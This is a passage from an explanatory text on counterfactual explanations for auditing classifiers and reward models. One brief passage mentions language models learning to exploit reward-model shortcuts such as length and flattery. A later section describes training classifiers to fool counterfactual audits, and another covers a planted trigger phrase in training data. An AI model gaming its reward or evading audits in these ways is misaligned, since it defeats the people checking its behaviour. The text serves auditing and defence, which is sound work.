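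Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier gets every version right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8 per cent on the originals and 84.2 per cent on the variants, and its consistency was 77.8 per cent. These figures imply that BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong, so in nearly all of the remaining 22 per cent of pairs it got exactly one right. Because the two versions have opposite labels, BERT must have given both the same answer in those pairs, even though the verdict had been reversed.

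Models scored lower on the variants than on the originals in all ten datasets in the study. The largest fall, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage. Harder examples don't explain the lower scores, at least on the four datasets where the researchers took the tests themselves. On film reviews, for example, they scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the variants.

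All these scores come from networks built in 2019 and 2020, which were tiny by current standards. Even then, pretraining had narrowed the gap on film reviews, as the comparison of BERT with the Bi-LSTM shows. The scores are evidence that such tests can find faults that ordinary test sets miss, but they are weak evidence about the language models now in use.

### Edits written by a program

Hand-written edits test whether a classifier follows the task. Searching for edits that flip its decision, as with images, can show what it follows instead. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a method that divides this search between the classifier and another language network, the editor.

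MiCE first uses the classifier's gradient to rank the words by their influence on the decision. It blanks out the most influential ones and gives the editor the remaining text and the name of the target class. The editor is trained to fill such gaps with words that suit a given class. It proposes 15 versions, and the classifier scores each one. MiCE tries blanking different amounts of the text, up to 55 per cent, to find a small amount that still flips the decision. If no version flips it, MiCE edits the most promising ones again, for up to three rounds.

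On film reviews, MiCE flipped every decision and changed 17 per cent of the words on average. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, it flipped 91.5 per cent of decisions and changed a third of the words. The edits are not strictly minimal, since a decision might stay flipped after part of an edit is undone. An auditor can check this by restoring the original words a few at a time.

One edit changed only the rating at the end of a glowing review, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's answer changed from "positive" to "negative". Ross and colleagues then examined the 902 reviews whose classification MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5 per cent of the words. The words it removed unusually often to make a review negative included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and those it inserted unusually often included "4". Counting words across many edits can show whether a single example is part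 of a pattern, and it is much easier than grouping altered pictures.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. A rating is good evidence of what the reviewer thought, and a reader might also be unsure about a review that praises everything but gives 4/10. But the classifier may have learned less from the prose than its accuracy suggests, which would be a problem for a developer who wants to classify comments without ratings.

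Ross and colleagues also planted a fault in the training data for the multiple-choice task. In a tenth of the data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer. The resulting classifier and a normal one both scored 84 per cent on the test, so accuracy didn't reveal the fault. The phrase appeared in 17.2 per cent of MiCE's edits for the faulty classifier. A heatmap of the original passages behind those edits could not have revealed the phrase, because they didn't contain it.

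This is encouraging, but it needs a control. MiCE's editor is normally trained on the classifier's training data, so it may have learned the phrase there and inserted it whether or not it helped change the prediction. In the published example, the edit also added a statement that supported the new answer. Deleting only the phrase from each edited passage would show how often the changed prediction depended on it.

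*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits without using the classifier being tested, so some edits flip the classifier's decision and others don't. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user can request a type of change, such as a negation or an insertion, and mark where it should go.

People then only have to label the edits. Labelling took a median of ten seconds per edit, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand in earlier work. The resulting tests were about as hard as the experts' contrast sets. Accuracy fell from 93.8 to 84.9 per cent on film reviews and from 91.6 to 72.3 per cent on sentence pairs. Programs can also suggest changes that people overlook. A person asked to reverse "It is great for kids" may write "not great" without thinking of "great for no one".

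Polyjuice can reveal specific faults in a classifier. In one example, the first sentence of a pair says that a woman is holding a baby by a window, and the second says that the woman is looking out of the window. The correct label is "neutral", since she may or may not be looking out, and it stays "neutral" if the second sentence is edited to say she is not. The classifier correctly predicted "neutral" when the edit used "is not", but it predicted "contradiction" when the edit used "isn't" or began with "No woman".

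Wu and colleagues then applied negations to 895 pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled "neutral". Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43 per cent of the time, and replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 92.8 per cent of the time. The effect of "no" therefore generalised, but the puzzling difference between "is not" and "isn't" did not. Some of these flips may be correct, because a negation can create a real contradiction, so calculating an error rate would require labelling the edited pairs.

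The choice of target class matters too. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied sentence pairs in which every important word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Classifiers tend to treat this overlap as a sign of entailment. The researchers removed the information about overlap from the classifier's internal features and kept only the direction that separates two chosen classes,

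u = w(entailment) − w(alternative)

where each w is the list of weights for one class. With "neutral" as the alternative, removing the overlap lowered the relative probability of "entailment" by 0.433. With "contradiction" as the alternative, it lowered it by 0.006. An auditor who searched only for edits from "entailment" to "contradiction" might never see the shortcut.

### What moves a reward model's score

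Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores, the language model can learn to exploit it.

A single score has no clear meaning, but a comparison does. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that the first is better is

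P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 73 per cent. Choosing the higher-scoring answer is a two-class decision, so *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) looks for counterfactual examples in the usual way, making the preferred answer worse until it loses or the rejected answer better until it wins.

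The language model GPT-4o wrote one edit for each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, politeness and length. Jiang and colleagues recorded how often the edit for each attribute reversed the preference. These rates also depend on how drastic GPT-4o's edits for that attribute were and how far apart the two original scores were, so they need careful interpretation. The edits reversed the preference from both sides in 69 to 80 per cent of the comparisons on two datasets with short answers, but in only 33 per cent on a dataset with long answers.

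Counterfactual edits can reveal differences between reward models that make the same choice. In one example, a user asked about a phone number, and two reward models with the same design but different training data both preferred the answer that withheld private information. Making this answer less polite or less assertive was enough to reverse the first model's preference. Only edits that concerned private information and informativeness reversed the second model's preference, which suggests that it had a better basis for this choice.

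In a conversation about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o made a cautious answer ruder by inserting "the hell", and the answer's score went up. To test this further, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of answers like "What do you mean?" and "What the hell do you mean?" Three small reward models preferred the rude version in 51, 56 and 75 per cent of the pairs. Two much larger models, which ranked high on a public benchmark, preferred it in 15 and 30 per cent. This is better evidence than the rates for whole attributes, because the edit is so small that little besides the rudeness can explain a consistent preference.

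Larger edits bring back the problem of the generator's side effects. If a language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, it may also tidy the grammar, and the reward model may respond to that change too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and compared only the two rewritten versions. The side effects of rewriting should then largely cancel out, as in the dermatologists' paired images.

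They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For 100 pairs per feature, they recorded how often a model preferred the version with the feature and how often it disagreed with the majority of three people. The second measure is essential because people may share the model's preference. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too, and the two disagreed in only about 15 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs.

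The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on roughly 40 per cent of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models that developers use as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people did so about half the time.

Some of these preferences may come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, labellers chose the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. Retraining the reward models on pairs in which the biased version loses cut their average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. However, disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before retraining.

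An edit can also change the prompt and leave the answers alone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) edits the user's message to name an answer that the user believes is right, then measures how often a reward model that had preferred the correct answer switches to the user's suggestion. Across five reward models and four question sets, the rate ranged from 11.7 to 86.9 per cent. The model that scored 11.7 per cent on one set switched in 51.0 per cent of cases on multiple-choice maths problems, so a low rate on one kind of question does not guarantee a low rate on another. Removing the internal direction that represents agreement with the user had mixed effects. For one model, it lowered the rate from 50.0 to 36.2 per cent on general-knowledge questions but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent on the maths problems.

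Features of an answer are also hard to separate from each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that flattery and excess length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal features, and that a language model trained to exploit one also does more of the other. Adding flattery usually adds words, so a test for flattery needs a control that adds the same number of neutral words. The same paper cites findings that scores rise with length partly because longer answers contain more information, so a repair that removed the whole effect of length would also remove the part due to information.

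### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A language model that has classified a text can also write the counterfactual edit. An auditor might ask it for the smallest change to a review that would have made it answer "negative". The reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so it needs testing. The auditor should submit the edited review in a new conversation, without the request that produced it, so that the model can't simply repeat the answer it predicted.

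The edit also has to be small. If an editing model replaces a whole review with abuse, the classifier will almost certainly label it negative, but the edit won't show which of the original words mattered. Restoring the original words step by step, as with MiCE, shows whether a smaller edit would have changed the label.

### Pictures with captions, and grammar

The same approach works for inputs that combine text with images. In one of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues extended, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For a true sentence about two similar chow dogs facing each other, they changed "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or kept the sentence and replaced a photograph. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.4 per cent on the original examples to 61.1 per cent on the edited ones, and it classified an original and all its edited versions correctly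 in only 30.1 per cent of the sets. Comparing results on the text edits and the image edits can show which input the classifier underuses.

One parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, scored 95.7 per cent on a standard test of English grammar but did badly on pairs of similar sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3 per cent of 150 such pairs, although each sentence had just two plausible readings. It seems to have learned which of the two words usually goes with "with" and ignored the rest of the phrase.

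## What finding, or failing to find, a counterfactual proves

Finding a counterfactual example proves that the classifier gives the target class to at least one input. A failed search does not by itself prove that no such input exists, because proving that requires ruling out every possible input.

How much a successful search proves depends on how the flip was checked. An auditor should save the altered image and run the classifier on the saved file, because rounding each value to one of 256 brightness steps can undo a flip very close to the decision boundary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a yearly contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks. The organisers now rerun every claimed flip in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the condition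 only to within 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as proof that a rival's opposite answer is wrong.

The proof also covers only a single input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a complex model that would have approved a loan at an income of £45,000 may not approve it at £50,000, or when the applicant is two years older. An applicant who is told only about the £45,000 will assume that it would in both cases, so the paper proposes telling people which interpretations of a counterfactual are valid for the model. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) strengthens the counterfactual by guaranteeing the changed class over a whole region of inputs.

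A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The generator may be unable to draw the feature that matters, the auditor may have allowed too small a change, or the optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that gradient-based searches can miss counterfactuals that exist or return needlessly distant ones. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer failed on nearly half of the tissue images in one test, but this doesn't show that the classifier's answers on those images can't be changed.

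### When a search does rule something out

If a search finds a counterfactual example at distance r from the original input and proves that no nearer one exists, then the classifier gives every input closer than r the same class as the original, since any input with a different class would have been a nearer counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues call this region a factual ball.

The bright square from the first section has such a ball. Its nearest counterfactual is about 0.506 away, so the classifier labels every picture closer than that "bright square". One of these pictures has a foreground of 0.4 and the same background of 0.9. Its square is dark by the task's rule, so the classifier gets it wrong. A large factual ball therefore doesn't show that the classifier is good, since it guarantees the same label even where the true class changes.

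Without proof that no closer counterfactual exists, the distance to the one we found is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest. If an ordinary search finds a counterfactual at distance 0.6, the nearest could be at 0.01.

### Why the nearest counterfactual is hard to find

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding the nearest counterfactual is easy. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10³⁰, and the nearest counterfactual overall may have any of these patterns.

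*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews proofs that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterfactual within a given distance of an input. No known method solves every such case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and one that did would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is easy for some other models, including single linear classifiers and single decision trees.

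The usual proof that finding a counterfactual is hard turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and the network's output crosses a threshold only if its input satisfies all of them. An algorithm that could always find a counterfactual could therefore solve the puzzle. Artelt and colleagues use a proof of this kind to show that approximation is hard too. For networks with yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter's objective, unless P = NP. They describe the difficulty of approximation for continuous inputs, such as pixel values, as largely unexplored.

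These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. The 2026 contest included 100 small networks built from such puzzles, half of them solvable, and four programs got all 100 right.

An exact search can use a general-purpose solver, as *CONFEX* does, to return the nearest counterfactual if there is one. It can also use a verification program to check repeatedly whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, narrowing the range after each answer. *DASH* (2026) observes that exact solvers can spend much of their time proving that a counterfactual is the nearest after finding it. *DASH* uses a faster search that gives up this proof, so, as with other inexact searches, its failure to find a counterfactual doesn't show that none exists.

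### What verification programs can handle

An auditor can choose a radius and prove that the ball of that radius around an input contains no counterfactual, without having to find the nearest one. The best programs in the contest first compute limits on how much the class scores can change within the ball. If the limits are too loose to prove this, the programs split the problem into cases, such as a certain unit being on or off, and compute tighter limits for each case.

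The table shows what the contest's winning program, α,β-CROWN, could prove about three networks. The radius is the most that any single pixel value may change, as a fraction of its range. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs. The program had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images | Radius | Classified correctly | Correct, with no flip in the ball | Ran out of time |
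|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The developers had trained these networks specially to make such proofs possible. This kind of training can lower accuracy, as the second row shows.

A network's size alone no longer makes verification impossible. On VGG-16, an older network with 138 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of the contest's questions. Some of these allowed changes to one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

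Proving that no flip exists remains difficult for vision transformers. The contest used two very small ones, with two or three layers, and a radius of 1/255. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. But the test's designers had removed nearly all images with a known flip, so a program that always answered "no flip" would also have scored 200. They warn that the test may not expose incorrect "no flip" answers. On the contest's other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked the required example. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require programs to supply proofs that others can check.

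### How little a ball covers

A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value move within a band 4/255 wide. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the ball fills at most

(4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³

of the space of possible pictures. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure exaggerates the problem. The comparison with a real shortcut is more telling. A half-transparent white watermark on a mid-grey background changes each pixel it covers by a quarter of the range, about 32 times the permitted 2/255. The watermarked picture therefore lies far outside the ball, and the proof doesn't apply to it. Such proofs settle whether an invisible change can flip the decision, which is a question about fragility.

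Balls can also describe visible changes if they limit something other than pixels. One of the contest's tests used a generator that slants handwritten digits, and the programs had to cover every picture it could draw within a certain range of slants. Six programs settled all 72 cases. This is closer to what an auditor wants, although the proof covers only changes that the generator can make. Another test covered movements of a camera in a room, with typical ranges of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

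### What 300 clean results show

An auditor who can't prove that a fault is absent can still estimate how common it might be. Suppose the auditor draws 300 images at random, makes a counterfactual example for each, and finds a fault in none. If a share p of all such images would reveal a fault, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

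If about 300 images reveal no fault, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such images would reveal one. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives a good approximation of this upper limit. After 20 clean results, the rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, and lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean results.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how often this procedure reveals a fault, which may be much less often than the fault occurs. If the search and the person reading its results together reveal the fault in only a quarter of the affected images, the upper limit on the share of images affected rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the generator can't draw the feature at all, the procedure would return 300 clean results however common the fault was, so those results set no upper limit on the share affected.

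Failed searches weaken the result as well. If only 160 of the 300 attempts produce a counterfactual, the limit is 1.9 per cent, and it applies only to images on which the search succeeds, because the classifier could have the same fault on all of the other 140.

The 300 images must also be drawn independently from the images the classifier will be used on. Three hundred tiles from ten patients' slides are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. If all the slides come from one hospital, the result is not evidence about other hospitals, where a different stain may cause the classifier to make mistakes.

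### Several counterfactuals for one decision

Most decisions have more than one counterfactual. If a smile classifier uses both the mouth and a copyright tag, changing either may flip its answer. Both counterfactual examples are correct, but an auditor who sees only the one with the changed mouth will miss the classifier's reliance on the tag. The explanation also depends on the choice of algorithm. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on a single case and got widely varying explanations.

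An auditor should therefore ask for several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested for applicants. One way to get them is to use a method that blocks changes it has already made.

Because one decision can have many counterfactuals, a developer can also choose to show the most flattering one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The second explanation changes only one feature, and the lender had said it preferred explanations that change few.

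Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the provider's own procedure. The difficulty is that the provider can choose the ranking afterwards. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the profiles that the model would accept are

- a man with the same job and age and an income of €28,000
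- a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000

The first counterfactual changes two features and the second changes three, so a rule that favours fewer changes ranks the first higher. But if the provider rescales the features and measures straight-line distance, the second is nearer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. The provider can then report the second, which hides the role of gender, and defend it as the nearest counterfactual under a standard distance.

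Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can rarely detect cherry-picking. Legitimate differences in settings often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. The researchers therefore recommend standardising the procedure and setting it in advance, rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. For an image audit, this would mean choosing the original images, the search method, its settings and its random seeds before anyone sees a result, and publishing every attempt.

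### Classifiers trained to pass an audit

A dishonest developer can even train a model so that the auditor's own search returns acceptable answers. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical auditor who uses counterfactuals to compare how hard recourse is for two groups, measured by the distance from a refused case to its counterfactual. If that distance is much larger for one group, the auditor suspects discrimination.

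They trained neural networks to look fair under this test while hiding a way for the favoured group to get the desired outcome with much smaller changes. The training set the network's weights together with one small change, δ, that the developer could add to any case from that group. It optimised for accurate predictions, for counterfactuals that required similar-sized changes in both groups without δ, and for counterfactuals that required only small further changes in the favoured group once δ had been added. In their illustration, raising or lowering a male loan applicant's age by half a year was enough to greatly reduce the other changes he needed for approval.

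The trick exploits searches that improve the input step by step and stop at the first solution they can't improve. The network is trained so that a search from the real case ends at a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly changed version ends at one much closer to the real case. An auditor who searches from the real case therefore mistakes the distant counterfactual for the nearest one.

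Slack and colleagues used two datasets. Communities and Crime describes American communities by 99 numerical features, and the task is to predict violent crime. The protected group was mostly black communities. German Credit describes loan applicants, and the search could change seven of their features. The protected group was women. On the crime data, Wachter's search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other, so the network looked fair. After the small change, the other group's average distance fell to 1.8. The manipulated network was 80.9 per cent accurate, against 81.2 for an unmanipulated one. Across four search methods and both datasets, the small change reduced the other group's distance by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.

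They also tried three defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the case worked best. A network trained to beat this search could shorten the hidden route by a factor of only 1.2, and its accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller network, though a network with a quarter of the weights lost about eight percentage points of accuracy.

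Slack and colleagues called for searches that guarantee the nearest counterfactual, since these can't stop at a more distant one. Exact methods such as *CONFEX* now offer this guarantee for models that a solver can handle, which excludes most image classifiers. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) suggests that counterfactuals on the data manifold may be more robust when the model changes. It is less clear whether they also resist deliberate manipulation. One of the four methods that Slack and colleagues attacked favours realistic results, but the hidden counterfactual still required less than half as much change to the input as the one the method returned.

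The attack assumes that the developer knows which search the auditor will use. An auditor can therefore keep the method secret, or use several, and rerun each search from slightly altered versions of the original inputs. Slack and colleagues tested the attack only on tabular data. It worked better with 99 features than with seven, which suggests that images may be more vulnerable, but its training includes a calculation that takes much more computation as the number of features grows.

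Other attackers may not need to control the training. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who tampers with the training data can make recourse harder for one person, a group or everybody, and that current methods and toolboxes are vulnerable to such tampering.

### What counterfactuals give away

Asking for more counterfactuals makes an audit harder to deceive, but each one also reveals something about where the decision boundary lies. For a linear classifier, one exact nearest counterfactual is enough to locate the whole boundary. The step from the bright square to its nearest counterfactual ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it, which fixes both the line's position and its direction.

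A neural network's boundary is curved, so copying it takes more queries than copying a straight one. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study this threat. Their attacker submits cases to a model, collects its predictions and counterfactuals, and trains a copy on both. The counterfactuals help because each one adds a case from the other side of the boundary, usually close to it, while the predictions alone may nearly all belong to one class. In tests on three tabular datasets, including income records and the COMPAS data on defendants, the attack produced copies that agreed closely with the original after few queries. *DualCF* (2022) proposes a more efficient attack, and *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes putting a hidden mark in the counterfactuals.

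Karimi and colleagues describe the same leak in terms of factual balls. Each exact answer reveals the class of every input in its ball, so an attacker could map the model by filling the space with balls. Even one ball can violate somebody's privacy. A rejected applicant who learns the distance to her nearest counterfactual also learns that the bank would reject a friend whose record lies within that distance of hers.

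Companies therefore have a reason to limit how many counterfactuals they release. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) predicts that firms worried about intellectual property or people gaming the system will give applicants little freedom to explore. Karimi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a minimum number of different counterfactuals to prevent cherry-picking, but concede that this would conflict with security. The conflict hardly arises for developers debugging their own classifier, since they already have the weights. It matters most for outside auditors, who need many counterfactuals from a company that has reason to withhold them.
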